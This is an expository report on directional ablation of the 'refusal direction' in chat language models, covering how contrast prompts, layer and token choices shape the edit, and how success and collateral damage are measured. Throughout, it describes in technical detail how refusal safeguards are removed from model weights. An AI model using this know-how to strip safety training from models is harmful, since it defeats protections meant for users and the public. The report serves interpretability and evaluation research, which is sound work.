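# How the choices made in extracting an ablation direction affect how specific the edit is

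## What an ablation direction is and why its origin matters

Directional ablation edits a large language model by removing one direction from the numbers that the model computes internally, with the aim of switching off one behaviour and leaving the rest alone. Researchers have applied it mostly to refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline certain requests, and most of them follow the recipe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They compute the direction from example prompts at a chosen point in the network, and different choices give different directions. An edit described as "removing refusal" may therefore remove only part of refusal, or remove other things as well.

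### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer carries a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the vector for later layers to read unless one of them deletes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

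No single entry has a fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore cannot look up a "refusal entry". If the model represents a concept linearly at all, the concept corresponds to a direction, a weighted mixture of many entries, which researchers have to estimate from data.

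Elhage and colleagues calculate that, by the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. They conclude that the neurons must share dimensions, so an estimated direction can easily pick up more than one thing.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like other language models of this kind, continue a sequence of tokens. To represent a conversation, the software wraps each message in marker tokens that show whose turn it is. The format, called a chat template, differs a good deal between model families, according to Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs*. A few template tokens sit between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply. These post-instruction tokens contain none of the request, but the model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches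 them, so they are a natural place to look for signs that it will refuse. In what follows, an activation is the residual stream at one token position and one layer.

### The ablation formula

Let x be an activation and let r be the ablation direction, a vector of length one. Directional ablation replaces x with

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x is a number that measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that lies along r, which the formula subtracts. Because r has length one, r·x' is exactly zero. The part of x at right angles to r doesn't change.

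Ablation subtracts an activation's component along r, so it changes activations with a large component a lot and leaves those with none unchanged. Activation steering, a related technique that supplies some of the evidence below, instead adds the same multiple of a vector to every activation.

One can apply the ablation formula while the model runs, at every layer and token position, or build it into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r(rᵀW), which removes the r component from everything the matrix can output. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent. If neither the residual stream nor a layer's output has a component along r, their sum has none either. The equivalence requires editing every such matrix, including the token embeddings, as well as any output biases. Ablating at only one layer is a weaker edit because later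 layers can write the direction back.

*The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of whether models represent harm directed at themselves, removed a "pain direction" from the weights and then checked the subtraction by measuring how far activations still extended along that direction during generation. The measurement was zero at every layer. This is a sensible check on the code, but the result would be the same for any direction, including a meaningless one.

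The direction usually comes from one layer and one token position, but the edit removes it from every layer and position. If the model also uses that direction for something else at another layer, or in the middle of ordinary text, the edit removes that function too.

### The 2024 finding and its caveats

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful activation. This gave a candidate difference-of-means vector for each layer and post-instruction token, from which a selection rule picked one per model. Ablating the direction of that vector sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful test instructions that the unedited models had almost always refused. In Llama 3 8B, the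 share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Ablation had little effect on scores on most general benchmarks. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction in each model is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

They were more cautious about the direction itself. They call the paper "more of an existence proof that such a direction exists" than a careful study of how best to extract one. They write that their method relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal. They also warn that the findings may not carry over to models they did not test, especially larger or proprietary ones. They acknowledge that the meaning of the directions "remains unclear". The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing the vector, but the vector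 itself could represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name.

One of their results makes it plausible that the direction encodes harm. They took the direction from each of four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base model, which has had no chat training and does not refuse by default. Harmful prompts lined up with the direction in the base models much as they did in the chat models. A direction that exists before a model has learned to refuse probably doesn't represent refusal alone. If it does encode harm, ablating it should affect tasks where the model needs to recognise harm but has no reason to refuse, such as sorting messages for a moderator.

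### What an impure direction does

Suppose that a model represents the target behaviour along a direction t, and some unrelated feature, say a formal tone, along a direction u at right angles to t. Suppose also that the extraction is slightly off and returns

r = 0.9t + 0.436u

This is a unit vector, since 0.81 and 0.19 add up to 1. Its cosine similarity with the target is 0.9, which most people would take for a good match. Now take an activation with an amount a of the target and an amount b of the unrelated feature. The dot product r·x is 0.9a + 0.436b, and the subtraction leaves

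target: 0.19a − 0.39b

unrelated feature: 0.81b − 0.39a

Ablation therefore leaves 19% of the target, removes 19% of the unrelated feature (formal tone), and adds some of each feature to the other with the sign reversed. An activation that starts with 10 units of the target and no formal tone ends up with 1.9 units of the target and −3.9 units of formal tone. The reverse case is more worrying as a side effect, because an activation with 10 units of formal tone and none of the target ends up with −3.9 units of the target, even though the prompt had nothing to do with the target.

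The same calculation works for any degree of impurity:

| Cosine between r and the target | Target left, and unrelated feature removed | Leak from each into the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 39% |
| 0.70 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 43% |

Leakage shrinks slowly as the extracted direction gets closer to the target direction. At a cosine of 0.99 between them, the edit removes almost all of the target, but 14% of each feature still leaks into the other.

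These percentages describe activations, and behaviour may not change in proportion to them because later layers are nonlinear. If a model refuses only when the target component exceeds some threshold, cutting the component to 19% could end refusal completely. The edit would then look perfect on a test of refusal, and the damage to the other feature would go unnoticed.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found something similar in a harmless setting by studying sycophancy, or agreeing with users whatever they say. Buchan computed the difference of means between Llama 3 8B's activations when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, then steered the model with it. Sycophantic agreement collapsed, but agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. This happened because the prompts separated agreement from disagreement, so the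 direction captured agreement in general. Sycophantic agreement was still affected much more. On items that the unsteered model had endorsed about equally often, agreement fell by 89% where it was sycophantic and by 14% where it was factual. A test that used only false statements would have missed the problem, because the unsteered model hardly ever agreed with them. This single-author study tested one small model and used steering, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ablation.

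Good results on the target do not show that a direction is the right one either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument for steering. To a first approximation, some directions in the residual stream have no effect on the output, so adding any of them to a steering vector makes no difference. The paper also compares two extraction methods on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. The pairs of vectors from the two methods had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the steered outputs scored almost the same. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two vectors that both had very little effect would also score almost the same.

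The mathematical argument holds up better, but it changes for ablation. In steering, the extra component is added to the activations and has no effect because later layers don't use it. Ablation subtracts a multiple of r, and r also determines how large that multiple is. The extra component therefore still enters the dot product and changes how much of the useful part the edit removes. As a result, two vectors that are interchangeable for steering can behave differently under ablation.

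### Success, collateral damage and specificity

In this report, success is how much an edit reduces the target behaviour on prompts that normally produce it. Collateral damage is any change the edit causes outside that behaviour. Specificity is how much the edit changes the target behaviour while leaving other behaviour unchanged.

The last term is closely related to one used in research on knowledge editing, which aims to update single facts in a model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines specificity by comparing the model's behaviour before and after the edit, on questions unrelated to it. The paper objects to the usual practice of scoring the edited model against an answer key. On one popular test set, only about a third of the official answers matched the unedited model's own answers. KL divergence is a natural way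 to make the before-and-after comparison, since it measures how far the edit has shifted the model's probabilities for the next token.

Collateral damage is harder to measure than success because it covers everything else the model does. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) notes that interventions can shift a model's style, persona or coherence, and that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to catching changes nobody anticipated. Not every change in the text is meaningful, however. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment on a behaviour it calls derailing. Ablating the fitted direction cut derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a second run. Ablating a random direction barely changed these counts, yet it still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. The random direction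 is a baseline for the effect of removing any direction at all, and the fitted direction has to reduce derailing by more than that baseline does. By this standard the edit partly succeeded, since some derailing remained in both runs.

### Why "we ablated the refusal direction" is incomplete

An ablation direction depends on the contrast prompts, token position, layer and method used to extract it, any later corrections, and the rule used to pick the final candidate. Without these details, a reader cannot tell which vector the edit removed or what else that vector might contain.

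Papers that use the same basic method still differ on these points. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites their method but compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) also sorts by observed refusals, using 64 scenes that each appear as a statement and as a question, and takes its direction from layer 52. A harmful request that the model answers belongs to the harmful group when prompts are sorted by topic, but to the non-refused group when they are sorted by the model's behaviour. Sorting by topic should therefore give a direction that leans towards harm, while sorting by behaviour should give one that leans towards the act of refusing.

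The choice of layer and token position can also depend on whether the model writes out a reasoning trace before it answers, as some recent models do. *From Latents to Wires*, a 2026 paper on editing models after training, extracts two directions from the same GLM model, one from layer 19 at the last template token with reasoning off, and one from layer 29 at the token that closes the trace with reasoning on. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes one direction from the template tokens and another from an average over the whole trace.

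The layer at which a direction is ablated can also affect which kind of refusal the edit changes. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into two parts. At layer 9, ablating the part tied to harmful requests did almost nothing, while ablating the other part had a moderate effect on its own category of prompts. Ablating the part tied to harmful requests began to have an effect only at layer 20. At layer 31, ablating it also changed the wording of refusals, from "I cannot provide" to impersonal warnings about the danger of the request.

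The most direct challenge to the phrase "the refusal direction" comes from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed 11 directions from 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosines between these directions were only 0.4 to 0.6. By the ablation formula, removing a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to another removes only a quarter of an activation that lies along the second. Broadly in line with this, ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the non-safety categories. The balanced test design puts the unedited model's refusal rate at 0.5, so the rates for some of those categories may hardly have changed.

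The 2024 finding partly holds. When Joad and colleagues added the directions instead of removing them, all 11 raised refusals on harmful and benign prompts in much the same way, and the main difference was in how the model phrased its refusals. But the name says little about which direction is meant, as their own settings show. For Llama 3 8B, they steered at layer 16, using the second-to-last token of the prompt, but took the direction for ablation from layer 12, three tokens earlier.

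## Measuring success and collateral damage

Researchers can extract many candidate directions for one behaviour and measure each in many ways. In Llama 3 8B, a single pair of prompt sets gives 160 candidates, one for each of five post-instruction tokens at each of 32 layers. Researchers who try them all before deciding what counts as success or damage will probably find some combination of direction and measure that makes the edit look successful and harmless. They should therefore choose the measures, the test prompts and the amount of damage they will accept before extracting any directions.

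An edit's measured success also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Arditi and colleagues ran the same edited Llama 2 7B under 12 system prompts. It complied with an average of 30% of harmful test requests, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. For Qwen 7B, the average was 77% and the standard deviation was 6 points. A researcher who chose the system prompt after seeing the results could report very different numbers for the same Llama model.

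*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tests whether removing refusal also changes how models make decisions. The study covered 21,600 decisions, with a frozen prompt and a main prediction registered beforehand. Both model families showed the predicted shift towards optimism, but expressed confidence rose in one and fell in the other. The study also traces an earlier finding, that the edit removed doubt, to a mismatch in compression. In the pilot comparison, the edited and unedited models had gone through different quantizers, programs that compress a model by storing its weights less precisely.

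### Measuring refusal

The cheapest measure of refusal needs no generated text. Chat models tend to start their refusals with one of a few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of these tokens at the first position of the reply, call the sum P, and compute the log-odds:

log(P / (1 − P))

A P of 0.5 gives a score of 0, a P of 0.95 gives 2.9, and a P of 0.01 gives −4.6. Computing the score takes a single pass through the model, so researchers can do it for every candidate direction.

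The measure is crude, however. For four of the five model families in the 2024 study, the only refusal token is "I", so a reply that starts with "I'd be happy to help" raises the score, while a refusal that starts with "Unfortunately" doesn't. The log-odds also don't measure the rest of the reply. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) describes an edit to Gemma 2 9B that removed the usual refusal openings, yet 116 of 240 replies still deflected the request. Researchers still use the measure, but often alongside another one. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses log-odds where the model writes nothing, and labels from the WildGuard classifier where it writes freely.

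Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering clearly changed whether a 7B and a 13B model preferred the refusing option when given both options. In open-ended replies, the same steering moved a 0-to-10 refusal rating by less than half a point, and the confidence intervals included zero.

Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase. The part of the reply searched and the number of phrases vary between papers. Arditi and colleagues search the whole reply for 12 phrases, Dang and Ngo search the first 200 characters for 21, and *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending models against this kind of edit, describes a matcher that searches the first 150 characters for 23. A refusal late in the reply therefore counts only under the first rule.

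No list of phrases covers every refusal. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) switched off 50 neurons in Qwen3 4B and classified its replies to 520 harmful requests. The main change was from first-person refusals ("I'm unable to assist") to flat statements that the thing requested is illegal and unethical. The model was still refusing, but a test that searches for refusal phrases could have recorded the edit as a success.

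Judge models, which read the full reply and classify it, avoid this problem. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to label replies as safe or unsafe. It labelled 15 of the ablated Llama 3 8B's 100 replies to harmful requests as safe. Only one of the 100 contained a stock refusal phrase, so at least 14 replies were labelled safe without containing one. In an example from the paper, a larger edited Llama model was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained why it is round. Replies also sometimes open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content.

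Refusal, harm and quality need separate measurements. *INSEP* has a judge model answer three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. A different model scores harm, so an error in one model doesn't affect both verdicts.

Researchers should also compare judges with people. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), two annotators labelled replies from 20 systems to the same ten prompts and agreed on 195 of 200. People can evidently usually tell a refusal from an answer. But ten prompts, half of them harmless, probably include few borderline ones, where judges most need checking.

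### When the text collapses

An edit can also break the model, so that it repeats the same word until it reaches the length limit. Such text neither refuses nor helps, and standard judges disagree sharply about whether it is harmful. Dang and Ngo ablated a difference-of-means direction at the last layer of Gemma 2 9B, and half of its 240 replies to harmful requests collapsed into repetition. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of the collapsed replies harmful, and Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.3%. The two judges largely agreed on the 120 fluent replies.

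A broken model looks perfectly safe according to the first judge, while according to the second, the edit appears to have removed refusal completely. The HarmBench classifier's instructions require an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, which may explain its low figure.

This disagreement can create a spurious effect. Dang and Ngo compared the standard direction with a corrected one that rarely caused collapse. Llama Guard classified the standard edit as successful on 64.8% of requests and the corrected edit on 18.4%. When Dang and Ngo counted collapsed replies as failures, the rates fell to 15.8% and 17.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

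Repetitive text compresses well, so they count a reply of at least 200 bytes as collapsed if a standard compression program shrinks it to under 20% of its length. Ordinary prose of that length shrinks to 40–60%. This test would miss a stream of unrelated words, which is equally useless but compresses poorly, so a coherence judge is still worth having.

Only one of the eight models collapsed in this way, and only with an edit at the last layer, so we can't infer from this study how common collapse is elsewhere. The problem with judges is more general. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass text through the same layers several times, reports that a judge can mark broken text as harmful compliance. The study filters out such text using thresholds that 92–100% of the output at full depth passes. Without the filter,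 the measured loss of refusal would have been exaggerated.

### KL divergence on harmless prompts

On a harmful prompt the edit is supposed to change what the model does. On a harmless one it should change almost nothing, which makes harmless prompts the natural place to look for damage. With p for the next-token probabilities before the edit and q for those after it, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

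Suppose that only three tokens can start the reply to some harmless request:

| Token | Before | After | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.2355 |
| "Here" | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 |

With natural logarithms, the contributions add up to a KL divergence of about 0.085. Identical distributions would give zero. Swapping p and q gives 0.092, so a report should state the order used.

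Whether a KL divergence of 0.085 is large is hard to tell. Arditi and colleagues reject candidate directions with an average above 0.1, so this edit would pass, although the probability of "Sure" fell by 20 percentage points. "Sure" is still the most probable token, so a model that always picks the most probable token would start its reply as before. If the three probabilities instead went from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the KL divergence would be only 0.007, but the top token would change, and the whole reply might change with it.

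An average can also hide a large change on a single prompt. Arditi and colleagues average the divergence over 32 harmless prompts. If 31 of them had a divergence of zero and one had a divergence of 3.1, which is very large, the average would be just under 0.1. They also measure divergence only at the first token of the reply, so they would miss a change that appears only in the third paragraph. Reporting the worst prompts along with the average, and measuring over whole replies, would help with both problems.

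### Loss on ordinary text

Loss measures how well a model predicts a whole passage rather than a single token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the passage, averaged over all of them, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Arditi and colleagues measured loss on The Pile, a large collection of mostly scraped web text. Ablation slightly lowered the loss in six of the 13 models and never raised it by more than 0.027. Llama 3 8B's loss, for example, rose from 2.348 to 2.362. On replies each model had written before it was edited, ablation raised the loss in all 13, by 0.003 to 0.068.

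The second test is more sensitive, partly because a model's own replies consist of tokens to which it assigned high probability, so almost any change to the model will make them less likely. The increase in loss is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Subtracting the difference-of-means vector at the one layer it came from reduced refusals about as well as ablation did, but raised the loss on these replies far more. In Llama 3 8B, subtraction raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it to 0.213. This suggests that ablation is the gentler of the two edits, though it doesn't show that ablation is harmless.

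### Capability benchmarks

Most claims that an edit leaves a model's abilities intact rest on benchmarks. Arditi and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), ARC (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood), among others. These are the changes, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family:

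| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most of these differences are indistinguishable from noise. The smaller models looked similar, except for Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. However, the tests didn't use the chat template, so they measured these chat models outside the format people use them in.

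A stable MMLU score is also weaker evidence of a specific edit than it appears. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, no edit moved MMLU by more than 0.7 points, yet one edit substantially changed 88% of Gemma 2 2B's answers to harmless requests. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to rank the correct letter above the other three, which it can still do when most of its prose has changed.

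A rewritten answer isn't necessarily worse, though. Dang and Ngo had a judge compare edited and unedited answers in both orders. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and edit, preferences were within 10 points of even. In the other, the judge preferred the unedited answers by 23.5 points. That loss didn't show up in MMLU scores, and the rewrite rate alone wouldn't have been enough to distinguish it from the harmless cases.

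### Is the fall in TruthfulQA damage?

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. A drop this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether it counts as damage depends on what the edit was supposed to remove.

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers topics close to those that models refuse, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. In their example, the models were asked why the government hides the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The unedited Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model said that there was no definitive proof and then offered reasons why a government might keep the secret. If refusing means declining to go along with a user, then correcting a false premise is a mild form of refusal, and the edit worked as intended. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away safety training lowered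 TruthfulQA scores, which makes it less likely that the drop is specific to ablation.

The case for calling it damage is stronger, at least from the reader's point of view, because someone told that an edit "removes refusal" would expect the model to answer more requests but wouldn't expect its answers to become less true.

The model can answer the UFO question helpfully and still reject its premise. Breaking down the TruthfulQA losses by category would help show whether they are collateral damage. If the losses are confined to conspiracies and stereotypes, they may come from the same mechanism as refusal, whereas losses on everyday misconceptions would point to a broader effect on truthfulness. Researchers have to decide how to count TruthfulQA before they run it, because afterwards they may be tempted to call any loss part of the intended effect.

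### Nearby behaviours

TruthfulQA was the only benchmark in the 2024 set closely related to refusal, and the only one whose score changed consistently. This suggests testing more behaviours related to refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) did so on a larger scale in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl. They edited Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods, aiming to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They tested each edited model on 18 datasets, which also covered reasoning, sycophancy, moral judgement and political views.

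For each dataset, let y be the model's score between 0 and 1. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves on its target:

effectiveness = (y after − y before) / (1 − y before)

If a model complied with 5% of harmful requests before the edit and 62% after it, effectiveness would be 0.57/0.95, or 0.60. Where a target has several datasets, the benchmark averages over them. For everything outside the target it computes what it calls entanglement:

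entanglement = √(average of (y after − y before)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes an improvement count the same as a deterioration. A single number can still hide a serious problem. If the score on one of 16 datasets falls by 20 points and the others don't change, entanglement is only 0.05.

Refusal was the easiest target. The two methods that ablate a difference-of-means direction were more than 50% effective on every model except Gemma 2 2B. But suppressing refusal changed scores on every other dataset except GPQA, a set of expert-level questions. Sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking got worse most consistently. Scores on commonsense morality fell by as much as 26%, though the effect varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B deteriorated severely on morality and explicit bias, while Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed.

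Testing only reasoning would have shown almost no collateral damage. Across all the targets, entanglement on reasoning stayed below 2%, while social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%. Edits meant to reduce hallucination also shifted political views, by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

Siu and colleagues format TruthfulQA as a choice between a true statement and a false one, so the model has no need to refuse. The scores still changed when they suppressed refusal, which counts against the idea that the fall in scores only reflects which questions the model is willing to answer.

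The study has limits. Its models are small by current standards, three of its five methods add a vector instead of ablating one, and Siu and colleagues describe the side effects without claiming to explain them.

### Why two axes are better than one ratio

Ranking edits by the ratio of success to damage can be misleading, because a weak edit can score well if it also does little damage. Siu and colleagues report a ratio of 6.70 for ablating a difference-of-means direction to suppress refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, and 7.05 for using a method called LAT to reduce bias in Gemma 2 2B. But the refusal edit was more than 50% effective, and no bias edit reached 20%. LAT's ratio is high because it did little damage.

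Some invented numbers show how far this can go:

| Edit | Success | Damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| D | −0.02 | 0.02 | −1 |
| E | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.2 |

A and B tie on the ratio, although A nearly eliminates the behaviour and B barely changes it. C ranks first because its damage is close to zero, where a tiny measurement error can double or halve the ratio. D and E both make the target behaviour slightly worse, and E ranks higher because it does five times as much damage. Negative ratios occur in practice, and several appear in Siu and colleagues' table.

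Plotting success on one axis and damage on the other avoids these problems. The unedited model is at zero on both axes, and an edit along a random direction can serve as a control. One edit is clearly better than another if it succeeds more and does no more damage. If it succeeds more but also does more damage, the choice depends on the use. A researcher studying how refusal works might accept damage that would rule out an edit for a deployed model.

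In Siu and colleagues' plot, removing the KL divergence filter on candidates made edits against refusal more effective but often more than doubled entanglement, which is a trade-off. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target kept the gain in effectiveness and brought entanglement back to near its earlier level, which is a plain improvement over the unfiltered edit.

Each kind of damage should have its own plot, or at least its own row in an accompanying table, because an average over reasoning and sycophancy doesn't show how much each one changed. The plotted points also need error bars. With 100 test prompts and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a small gap between two edits may be due to chance.

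## Choosing the contrast prompts

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts in one set are longer, politer or more often about medicine, the vector will include length, politeness or medicine along with the behaviour the researcher wants to isolate. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering a model's choice of words, notes that contrast prompts often differ in length, sentence structure, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing as well as in the intended concept. The choice of prompts therefore largely determines what the direction represents.

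### How unwanted differences get in

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for caution, meaning a model's habit of adding warnings such as "see a doctor if the pain continues". One prompt that draws a warning is "My knee has hurt for two weeks since I took up running. Which stretches would help?" The researcher could contrast it with any of these:

| Contrasting prompt | What differs besides caution |
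|---|---|
| "Name a good soup." | Topic, length, first person, question or command |
| "My commute has taken two hours since I changed jobs. Which podcasts would help?" | Topic |
| "My knee has felt fine for two weeks since I took up running. Which stretches would help?" | Whether anything hurts |

Averaging over many prompts removes random differences between prompts, but it keeps any consistent difference between the two sets. If all the cautious prompts are about health and all the others are about food, the extracted direction will include as much of the difference in topic with a thousand prompts as with ten.

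Published contrast prompts can differ in more than the intended trait. For formality, Venkatesh and Kurapath pair "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts also differ in medium and audience, so steering with the resulting vector could push a model towards writing emails as well as towards formal language.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures how much harm a lopsided mix of topics can do. The experiment used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and compared two sets of examples of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic group. With the lopsided set, a vector computed from mean activations had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565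 to 0.306. Subtracting the known topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the vector still contained the concept. The skew was deliberate and extreme, but by the ablation formula, removing a direction with that cosine would delete 72% of the topic from every activation.

The form of a question also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* gave Llama 3.1 8B the same questions on hazardous subjects in open-ended and multiple-choice form. For questions the model usually refused in open-ended form, the activations had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and below 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. A "harmful" set made up of multiple-choice questions would therefore activate the refusal direction much less than its subject matter suggests, though the effect was weak and noisy in Qwen3 8B.

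### The main contrast designs

Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful instructions with generic harmless ones. Both kinds are easy to find, and they differ so much that even a small sample gives a stable direction. But the generic instructions are often about everyday subjects such as cooking or travel, so the direction can capture differences in subject matter, tone and harmfulness as well as refusal.

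The prompts in a matched pair share a topic and often most of their wording. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour and builds both prompts in a pair from the same template, with the behaviour expressed in one and suppressed in the other. Its separate prompts for detecting side effects must give a behaviour the chance to appear without naming it. The same rule would be sensible for contrast prompts, because if the cautious prompts all asked for "advice with warnings", the direction would partly represent the word "warnings".

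Sorting prompts by whether the model refused them should make the direction reflect refusal more than harm, especially if every prompt is harmful. But the refused prompts may still be more blatantly harmful than the answered ones, or cover different topics.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that sorting examples by outcome can go badly wrong. In its harmless test task, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and the paper contrasts examples the model got right with examples it got wrong. When most of the errors fall in one class, this is nearly the same as contrasting the two answers, so the vector mainly pushes the model towards a label. Replacing the difference of means with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, did not help because the fault was in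 the contrast. One of the paper's remedies is to balance the classes within both groups. For a refusal direction, the equivalent check is whether the refused and answered prompts cover the same topics in similar proportions.

Joad and colleagues compared two of these designs in Gemma 2 9B. Both designs started with activations on the same kind of refused harmful prompts and subtracted activations on prompts the model answered, which were harmless in one design and harmful in the other. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

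Two directions can have a cosine of 0.5 without sharing any concept. If three sets of prompts have mean activations that are all equally far apart, the means form an equilateral triangle, and the differences between them are its sides. Two sides that meet at a corner make an angle of 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. Two directions that have one prompt set in common can therefore look related only because of that set.

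The last design uses a separate set of prompts for each kind of refusal, which lets researchers examine whether "refusal" is a single phenomenon.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The 11 categories that Joad and colleagues compared come from four public datasets. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four cover requests that lack necessary information, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model doesn't have, or treat the model as a person. The researchers computed each category's direction from 32 prompts in that category and 32 harmless ones.

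The directions fall into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for the other four categories. These are some of the cosines in Gemma 2 9B, with the share of an activation along one direction that would remain after ablating the other:

| Pair of directions | Cosine | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 | 16% |
| Unsupported and indeterminate requests | 0.80 | 37% |
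| General safety and help with crimes | 0.73 | 46% |
| General safety and indeterminate requests | 0.31 | 90% |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 | 98% |

Ten of the 11 categories share one pool of harmless prompts. This was reasonable, since any difference between those ten directions then comes from the refused prompts, but it also raises the cosines, for the reason given above. The typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 are about what one would expect from categories that share only their harmless pool. The value of 0.92 is much harder to explain that way.

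The similar effects of adding the directions depend partly on the strength used. At the highest strength in Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, which left little room for differences between them. At a lower strength, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 47% with the direction for incomplete requests to 100% with several safety directions. In Qwen 7B, adding the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed refusals.

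The differences in phrasing were clearest in Gemma. Every refusal from the direction for unsupported requests cited the model's limitations, while the safety directions mostly produced refusals on ethical or legal grounds. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, and found that the categories share many features.

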